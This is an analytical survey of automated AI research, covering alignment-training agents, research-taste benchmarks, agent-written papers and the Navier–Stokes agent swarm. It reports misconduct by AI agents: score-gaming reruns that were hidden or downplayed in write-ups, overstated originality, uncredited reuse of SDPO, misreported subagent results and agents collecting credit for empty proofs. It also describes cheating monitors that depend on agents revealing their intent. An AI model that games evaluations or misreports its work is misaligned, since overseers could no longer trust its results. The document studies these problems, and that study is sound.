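In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader task with better-protected scores. (Chen Yueh-Han, the first author, did not write the survey of recursive self-improvement.) Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and each run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents tried 1,601 methods in all.

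For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. Raising a model's score from 50% to 80%, for example, closes 0.6 of the gap. They then combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on another, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its combined score is zero.

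Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods, which Chen and colleagues then ran. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours.

These comparisons are also uneven. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The most quoted numbers compare the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap on deception, with the average human proposal, which closed 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%. Chen and colleagues read the result as a case for dividing the work so that people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

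### Checks against overfitting

In April the agents had submitted predictions, which made it easier to exploit the test. In August they submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. A second Claude read each method's code before training and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw the result, so it couldn't invent a justification later.

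The gains held up in several further tests. On a benchmark hidden from the agents, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They beat the untrained model in almost every comparison in Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and a judge scores the result. Petri is the cleanest of these tests because Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to examine further. However, Claude was both the provoker and the judge, so it may share blind spots with the agents that designed the methods.

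The variety of benchmarks mattered. When agents worked against a single benchmark, the result didn't carry over to others.

The check on general ability was the weakest. Methods had to avoid significant losses in knowledge, maths and following instructions, but the tests were so small that a method could lose about 11 points without failing. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance. As with the agents in RSI-Env, some of the gain in one skill seems to have come from weakening another.

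A monitor that read the agents' records afterwards confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), fewer than might have been expected after April. Most were attempts to get a lucky score by repeating a run, and none became a reported result. The monitor relies partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

### Less need for human directions

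Chen and colleagues did not reproduce one of the April findings. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving the five agents in a team different human ideas didn't help either. The newer model may need less guidance, or these problems may have more obvious solutions.

Human knowledge still reached the agents through the research literature. Before each run, four other agents surveyed published work, and 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues left out the survey, the share of the gap closed for flattery fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Leaving out the shared forum lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from one run, but the agents seem to have benefited from published work at least as much as from one another's results.

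Another experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement, because a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's alignment training. After more than 50 attempts, it found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri couldn't also serve as an independent test. The agent could choose the training data but not the training method, and it improved the model's conduct, not its ability to do research.

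All these loops relied on quick experiments. An agent with 48 hours has time for at most 96 half-hour training runs, but if a failure shows up only after two days of work, the agent can test only one idea. Chen and colleagues expect slow feedback to hold back alignment research more than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Other failures are so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for them, so agents have no score to raise.

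## Automated AI research without a ready-made score

When no benchmark exists, someone has to decide what would count as an answer, which experiments could provide it and whether the results are convincing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) calls this ability research taste and distinguishes it from implementation, which means writing the code and running the experiments. If agents can only implement, people still have to prompt and review them, and premise 3 fails for research.

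In two recent tests of research judgement, agents fell far short of human researchers. In a third, the best agent beat experts at choosing experiments. Much of the difference comes from how much of the problem people had settled before the agents started.

### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents could find an idea as good as one that people had recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval. The agent has to invent a method for post-training, the stage in which developers teach a text-predicting model to do useful work. The human idea to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

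Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. They could measure how well a trained model performed, but they had to come up with the idea, implement it, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's improvement over the existing method each agent achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that scored 53.5 would have achieved 35% of the improvement. Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, apparently by reusing earlier methods it knew about. But its method slowed training, and at similar training times it reached only 15%. Fable 5 reached 2%, according to the full report (Owen, 2026).

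The agents' write-ups made these results look better than they were. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs in search of a lucky score, as some agents in the weak-to-strong project had done. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. People had to check every result to find these problems.

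While Epoch AI was finishing the study, developers released newer models that had probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original method, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. So the agents had trouble both finding a good idea and making it work. Astra's score doesn't show whether it would have invented the method itself. The study also covered only one task, so it can't establish how often agents would succeed on others.

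### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score altogether. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had an agent write its own paper on each. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a model for tables has changed in character.

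The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Each run had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credit for GPUs. The agent could search the web, start subagents and request reviews from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked for a clearer rewrite, but gave no advice about the research.

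The agents did all the engineering, including repairing rented GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the original authors gave the persona paper a 2 (reject) on a six-point scale and the table paper a 1 (strong reject).

The reviewers' main complaint was that the evidence didn't support the conclusions. The agents had relied on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data. In the table paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

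The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after quick, weak tests. If a small experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that tests three correct ideas once each will reject all three 34% of the time. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The table agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left before the original deadline. Each agent tried its most ambitious idea first, so rejecting ideas too early left it with the weakest one.

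In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended accepting the papers, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but the papers needed better experiments or a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, they repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same problems. Sol did find a real dataset, but it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and contributed nothing new. They couldn't test Fable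 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have affected its performance in Epoch AI's test.

### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks, each with a fixed problem and a clear score. They keep the real tasks secret but published an example they didn't use. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of web text in nine languages from a pool about ten times as large. The aim is to make a small model trained on the selection predict high-quality text as well as possible.

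The model under test is the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one GPU and reports back. The Researcher never sees the code, and a monitor checks that the Researcher's descriptions don't leave research decisions to the Coder. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours have passed. The 24 human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same Coder and budgets. The best expert attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

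Jaffe and Sherburn measure how efficiently each Researcher used the GPU. They take the lower of the two final scores and compare how long the expert and the model needed to reach it:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model used all 40 hours to reach a score the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

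Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but the result barely changes if that task is left out for the experts too. The comparison is fairly strict because it sets the average of several model runs against the best human attempt. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final results, measured relative to the expert's improvement over a weak starting solution, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

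Both trends can be true because progress usually slows towards the end of a project. Suppose an expert achieves 95% of their final improvement after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that ends at 95% gets a multiplier of 0.5, and one that ends at 100% gets a multiplier of 1, so a result only about 5% better doubles the multiplier. The three-month figure therefore measures savings in GPU time, not how fast agents' discoveries are improving.

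The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between Researchers' scores reflect their choice of experiments more than their programming. The scores don't measure how well a model can implement its own ideas or find a mistake by reading the code. Splitting the jobs made little difference for Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 as a Researcher and 0.80 when it did both. A newer model that programs better than the Coder might score higher doing both jobs.

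The test also leaves out the choice of problem, and it required little invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and some changed a known method. None of these, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component that was new to the literature. So the models' lack of invention doesn't explain any difference from people on these tasks, but beating the experts here is little evidence of whether models can invent.

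The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. An agent that rarely does this can discard a good idea after an unlucky run or pursue a weak one after a lucky run, and both happened in the longer projects.

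Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks to see how much the models relied on it. The agents could no longer see their results on the validation data or learn how the scoring worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The models nearly always built their own tests, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly. The experts had been able to see the score, so 0.54 probably understates how well Opus 5.0 would compare with people working under the same conditions.

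### When agents judge agents

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%, graded by the standards Epoch AI applies to human work.

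*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported newer results in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

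This preference is a known problem with model judges. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark for visual design, cites a 2023 analysis of it by Zheng and co-workers. It matters for agent loops because many of them use one model to produce work and choose what to keep. Suppose a model's own draft deserves 60 points and an alternative from outside the group deserves 68. If the model adds 10 points to anything that resembles its own writing, it will keep the worse draft. Every copy of the model will do the same, so a vote among copies wouldn't help. If the group then trains on the drafts it kept, the bias could become stronger.

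The bias does less harm when a judge compares several drafts by the same model, because it raises all their scores. It does the most harm when the judge has to recognise a better idea from outside the group, or decide whether the group's work is good enough to stop. Scoring with a test suite or a hidden set of answers avoids this bias.

Agents can still catch some of each other's mistakes. In the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the orchestrator, which was told to check their work, caught all five. The reviewing subagent rejected the papers written by its own model, though usually with a "weak reject", while the human experts rejected them more clearly. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A proper test of the reviewer would need to include some good papers.

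### Who sets the question

People chose the research question in all of these projects, as they did for Anthropic's nine weak-to-strong researchers. A few newer benchmarks examine that choice. In *TASTE*, Anthropic asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and 92 comparisons are barely enough to distinguish 60% from that.

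*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature published no later than 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The comparison measures how well models anticipate researchers more than how good the models' ideas are, since an excellent proposal that nobody else pursued would score badly.

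The same division appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

AI companies report that their models work more independently than these results suggest. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt, and Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Both claims are compatible with the tests. Post-training a model can consist largely of applying known methods, which agents do well. A count of decisions also weights the choice of question the same as any choice that follows from it.

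The age of the models explains only part of the disagreement between the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched the best experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal, yet it also wrote both of the rejected papers, so the tasks must account for much of the gap. TasteVal gave the model a fixed problem and a quick, reliable score, while Kirgis and colleagues left it to decide what evidence would be convincing. Inventing new methods seems to be a separate difficulty. When Prime Intellect ran newer models on its training competition without internet access, they differed widely in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

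The rejected papers are still weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Opus 5.5's multiplier in TasteVal is nearly three times that of Opus 4.8, and some of that improvement may carry over to open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and Epoch AI plans to repeat InnovationEval. An accepted paper from one of these models would show that the weakness behind the rejections was temporary. Epoch AI would learn most by giving Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra a method too recent to be in the model's training data. To test whether agents could work without human direction, researchers would also have to let them choose the question and have experts judge, without knowing who chose it, whether it was worth answering.

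## Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

People stated many mathematical problems precisely long ago, and a computer can check the answers. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents solved one of the most famous of these problems in 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result by far the most important proof an AI model had produced.

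### Can a fluid's speed become infinite?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. They apply Newton's second law to each small parcel of fluid. For a fluid of constant density with velocity *u*, pressure *p* and viscosity *ν*, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*

The left side is the acceleration of a parcel as it moves with the flow. On the right are the push from differences in pressure, the drag from viscosity, and any outside force *f*, such as stirring. (The density is set to 1.)

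The open question was whether motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth. The term (*u*·∇)*u* grows with the square of the velocity, so fast motion might make itself even faster. A speed that grows at a rate equal to itself becomes very large but never infinite. If the rate equals the square of the speed, a speed that starts at 1 reaches 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and infinity at time 1. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or blow-up. Viscosity smooths out differences in speed, but for about 90 years nobody could prove whether it always prevents blow-up.

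OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid at rest can blow up under a smooth force, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in the equations. Their solution is a vortex that grows longer and thinner as it spirals inwards. The energy in a given volume depends on the square of the speed, so each time the speed doubles, the fast region must shrink to about a quarter of its volume or less to keep its energy from growing. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the equations stop describing it at that point.

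The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one wins the prize. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no outside force stays smooth forever, and C and D state that a fluid with a smooth outside force can break down. The agents proved C and D. Their proof doesn't settle whether a fluid with no outside force can break down.

### How the agents worked

On 1 September, researchers at OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. They had recently started training an unusually capable model, so they tried it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message one another, and gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups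 and versions C and D to others.

OpenAI also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that a fluid can blow up under these equations even with no outside force. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof.

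They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and prompted the agents again with those insights. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so they seem to have done a lot of work between messages. OpenAI doesn't explain how the members of a group divided the problem, repaired each other's errors or decided which ideas to drop. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much the group differed from thousands of separate searches.

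*OEIS Open* (2026), a study of conjectures about number sequences, describes a smaller system that selects which ideas to pursue. Its agents, built by Tsoukalas and co-workers, share a collection of unfinished Lean proofs with the gaps marked. Some agents edit the proofs, while others rank them by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns the rankings into Elo scores, like those of chess players, and uses them to choose which proofs to develop next. Lean can confirm a finished proof, but it can't determine whether a proof with three gaps is closer to success than one with ten, so the search depends on the agents' rankings until a proof is complete.

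### Model, numbers, time or verifier

A stronger model clearly mattered. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched the agents to a further trained version during the run. Strong models had also solved well-known problems with much less help. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours, while Navier–Stokes took up to 880,000. In May, a chatbot settled the 80-year-old "unit distance" conjecture in geometry after a straightforward query, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

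How much using 10,000 agents helped is much less clear, because OpenAI published no run that changed only the number of agents. A single success doesn't show whether the number of agents or the model's ability mattered more. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, 10,000 agents would have a 63% chance of at least one success. If each agent were ten times as likely to succeed, 1,000 agents would have the same chance. The real agents also shared ideas, which could have made extra agents more or less useful.

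Running for longer probably helped too, since the agents had time to solve the Euler problem and build on that solution. But more time and more agents were not enough to solve every problem. The agents used roughly 170 billion of their 300 billion or so tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI reported no solution to any of the other Millennium problems. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

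Lean, the exact verifier, may have mattered least during the search, since OpenAI describes the Lean work as starting after the agents had reached their solution. The agents could run code, so they may have checked parts of the argument earlier, but OpenAI doesn't mention it. Lean was most clearly useful afterwards, when GPT-6 Astra could formalise a stronger model's work and mathematicians could trust the theorem without first reading notes from thousands of agents.

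### What a proof checker checks

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. An accepted proof establishes that the theorem, as written in Lean, is true, but not that a proof written in English is correct, even if an AI supposedly translated one into the other.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The polynomial

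*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model found the right factors and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who looked only at Lean's verdict would have concluded that the original argument was fine.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the written paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, whereas the closest Lean result uses *m* + 5. The Lean lemma is therefore weaker, though evidently still strong enough for the main theorem. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. The mismatch matters most to anyone who wants to reuse the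 written lemma. Agents that build on one another's work can avoid the problem by reusing the Lean version.

They also prove that translating mathematical English faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem that no computer program can solve in every case. That result is about all possible texts, so a mathematician can still check one particular statement, and someone has to. If the Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes problem had left out the requirement that the force be smooth, the agents could have put in an infinite force by hand. Lean would then have accepted a worthless proof.

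Without a formal checker, people have to read much more. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes agents working in parallel on open questions about Banach spaces, a central subject in analysis. The agents kept a shared record of which questions each was pursuing, and their instructions told them not to call a proof complete if it relied on an unproved step. This reduced overclaiming but didn't eliminate it, and several claims changed status after review.

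### What people supplied

The Navier–Stokes run involved considerable human prompting. People chose the problems, assigned the versions, added the Euler problem, recognised that its solution made Navier–Stokes more promising, moved the agents and arranged for groups to learn from one another. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but under the "direction" of OpenAI's mathematicians. People made only a handful of these decisions in 88 hours, so waiting for them can't have slowed the run much, but the decisions determined what thousands of agents worked on.

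The use of the Euler proof comes close to premise 4, that the gains from one round feed into later ones. Agents solved one problem, and their solution helped other agents with a harder one. People gave the solution to the second group, but an orchestrator could plausibly have done the same, since it only had to notice that the two problems were related. The solution did not make the agents more capable in general. Their weights improved during the run because OpenAI was still training the model, not because of anything the agents had discovered.

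Earlier human work also mattered, although OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify the papers its agents relied on. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already realised that the outside force might be enough to make such equations blow up. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up their approach about a year before the announcement. Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI models extensively, and on 15 August they proved that the Euler equations with an outside force can blow up.

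### The credit dispute

News of that result started the rumour that led OpenAI to begin. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives the dates. Lean verified the pair's first AI-generated proof on 22 August, and they began turning it into readable papers. OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September. Buckmaster contacted an OpenAI mathematician on 3 September, and the agents reached their solution two days later.

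OpenAI agrees that it started after hearing the rumour and that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The results also differ, since OpenAI's Euler proof needs no outside force and the pair had not solved Navier–Stokes.

It is unclear whether the pair's work influenced the model indirectly. They had put all their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. OpenAI considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The two sides also disagree about what they said in private conversations. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration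 warning that competition among AI companies could damage the subject.

The dispute shows how much a small amount of human information can matter, although it doesn't establish that OpenAI copied a proof. OpenAI mistakenly believed a rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes, which gave it a reason to think that such problems were within reach and worth millions of dollars of computing. Willison compares this with computer security, where the rumour of an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone with agents to find it. The rumour about Navier–Stokes contained no mathematics, but it was an external signal about where to look.

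### Other proofs, with and without a guide

Several other major proofs followed that autumn. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Anthropic, proofs by both OpenAI and Anthropic of a long-standing conjecture about how hard polynomials are to compute, and OpenAI's exact answer to how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size.

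One is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, posed with Andris Ambainis. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Take the polynomial

0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. If the conjecture is true, any polynomial of low degree whose value varies enough has a bit with substantial influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer could read that bit, look for the next influential one and soon predict a quantum computer's answer. So a quantum computer couldn't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially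 fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) reports that it ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model in its own research system and had a complete proof on the third day. The proof assistant Lean verified the proof, which builds on earlier ideas by several mathematicians. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and in the process it improved the result twice. The proof raises the same question as the Navier–Stokes proof about what made it possible. Aaronson says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he doesn't know what role PSI's harness played compared with the model.

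In the other case, a mathematician worked with the agents. Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but some larger number systems lack this property. If we allow multiples of √−5, for example, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). A system's class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often different kinds of class group occur. One of their predictions concerns the elements whose fifth power is the identity. Each class group has 1, 5, 25 or some higher power of 5 of these elements, and Cohen and Lenstra predicted an average of exactly 2 over all the systems built from square roots of negative numbers.

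Google DeepMind published a proof of this case on 2 December 2026. 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) says that mathematicians proved the corresponding prediction for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they couldn't even show that the average had an upper limit. It names Carlo Pagano, of Concordia University and DeepMind, as the only human collaborator. The agents ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, and one of the two systems involved, Cogentic, also wrote the main theorems in Lean. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), DeepMind says Cogentic made the discovery under Pagano's guidance. "Guidance" could mean suggesting the key idea or only choosing which of the agents' ideas to pursue, and these would have very different implications for whether agents need human prompting.

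A week earlier, Google had released six papers that Cogentic produced from problem statements with no mathematician involved, according to 杨 (2026) in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*. One paper improved the best proven speed for factoring large numbers with a randomised method, a record that had stood since 1992, though the method is too slow to be useful in practice. These papers are better evidence for premise 3 than the Navier–Stokes proof because, although someone still had to supply the questions, agents did all the work from there to the answers.

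### Credit for empty proofs

Agents working on mathematics can also spread a bad idea. According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), one of 100 agents in a simulated mathematics conference run by Google DeepMind found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents objected to the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The rest of the contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, and people read the complaints only after it was over.

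The agents that objected were right, but they couldn't change how the contest awarded credit. A group can therefore contain good reviewers and still fail if nobody with the power to act listens to them in time. People's slow response also did real harm here. Removing people would have helped only if some agent had the authority to stop the contest or fix the scoring, and the cheating agents could have misused that authority. The problem extends beyond mathematics. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that a swarm of agents at OpenAI also cheated on a cybersecurity test in 2026.

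### Work that resembles mathematics

An exact verifier becomes more valuable as the number of agents grows. Suppose 10,000 agents each submit a proof and only one is correct. Lean would accept only that proof. A reviewer that accepted it along with 1% of the bad proofs would let through about 100 bad ones, so an accepted proof would have only about a 1% chance of being right.

Mathematics has other advantages for loops. Agents need no new observations, because the axioms already determine which proofs are valid. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and one success is enough. Agents can also make many attempts in parallel. Anthropic says that simple swarms are already useful for problems that divide easily into parallel parts, but agents still struggle when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals.

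Some work in computing shares most of these features. Agents can search for faster algorithms or prove that a program meets a specification. Searching for security flaws is similar, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. Engineering design is a less certain case. Agents can try thousands of designs in a simulator, but building a prototype to confirm that the best one works takes time and money. Medicine and management fit even less well, because a failed attempt can hurt people and the result may take years to appear.

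Even within mathematics, loops are better suited to solving problems than to posing them. People had posed the Navier–Stokes problem, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and the Cohen–Lenstra predictions years or decades before any agent worked on them. Cohen and Lenstra contributed by guessing a pattern that other mathematicians would find worth proving. Agents can use Lean to check a proof of such a guess, but not to decide which guesses are worth making.

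## Whether the gains from more agents compound

A group of about 10,000 agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof, but we can't infer from one success what a million would achieve. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that extra agents mostly add speed. He says they can finish many problems sooner, but on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

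His argument concerns premise 4, that the gains from one round feed into later ones. If each generation of agents sped up research more than the last, AI could pass human ability very quickly. If the gains shrink, agents might still reach general intelligence, but without a sudden take-off. The blogger who introduces the essay on Noahpinion isn't sure how much the question matters while the underlying models keep improving so fast.

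### The growth model

Much of the dispute is about two numbers in one equation. Economists first used it to describe innovation in general, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

The left side of the equation is the speed at which *A*, the efficiency of AI software, improves. More efficient software needs less computing to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues credit better algorithms with cutting the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *L* is the number of agents doing research, *λ* measures how much more research gets done when more agents work in parallel, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

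If *λ* were 1, doubling the number of agents would double the speed of research. A lower *λ* means agents repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. The table shows how many times faster research would go with more agents.

| *λ* | 100 times more agents | A million times more | A billion times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 63 | 500 |
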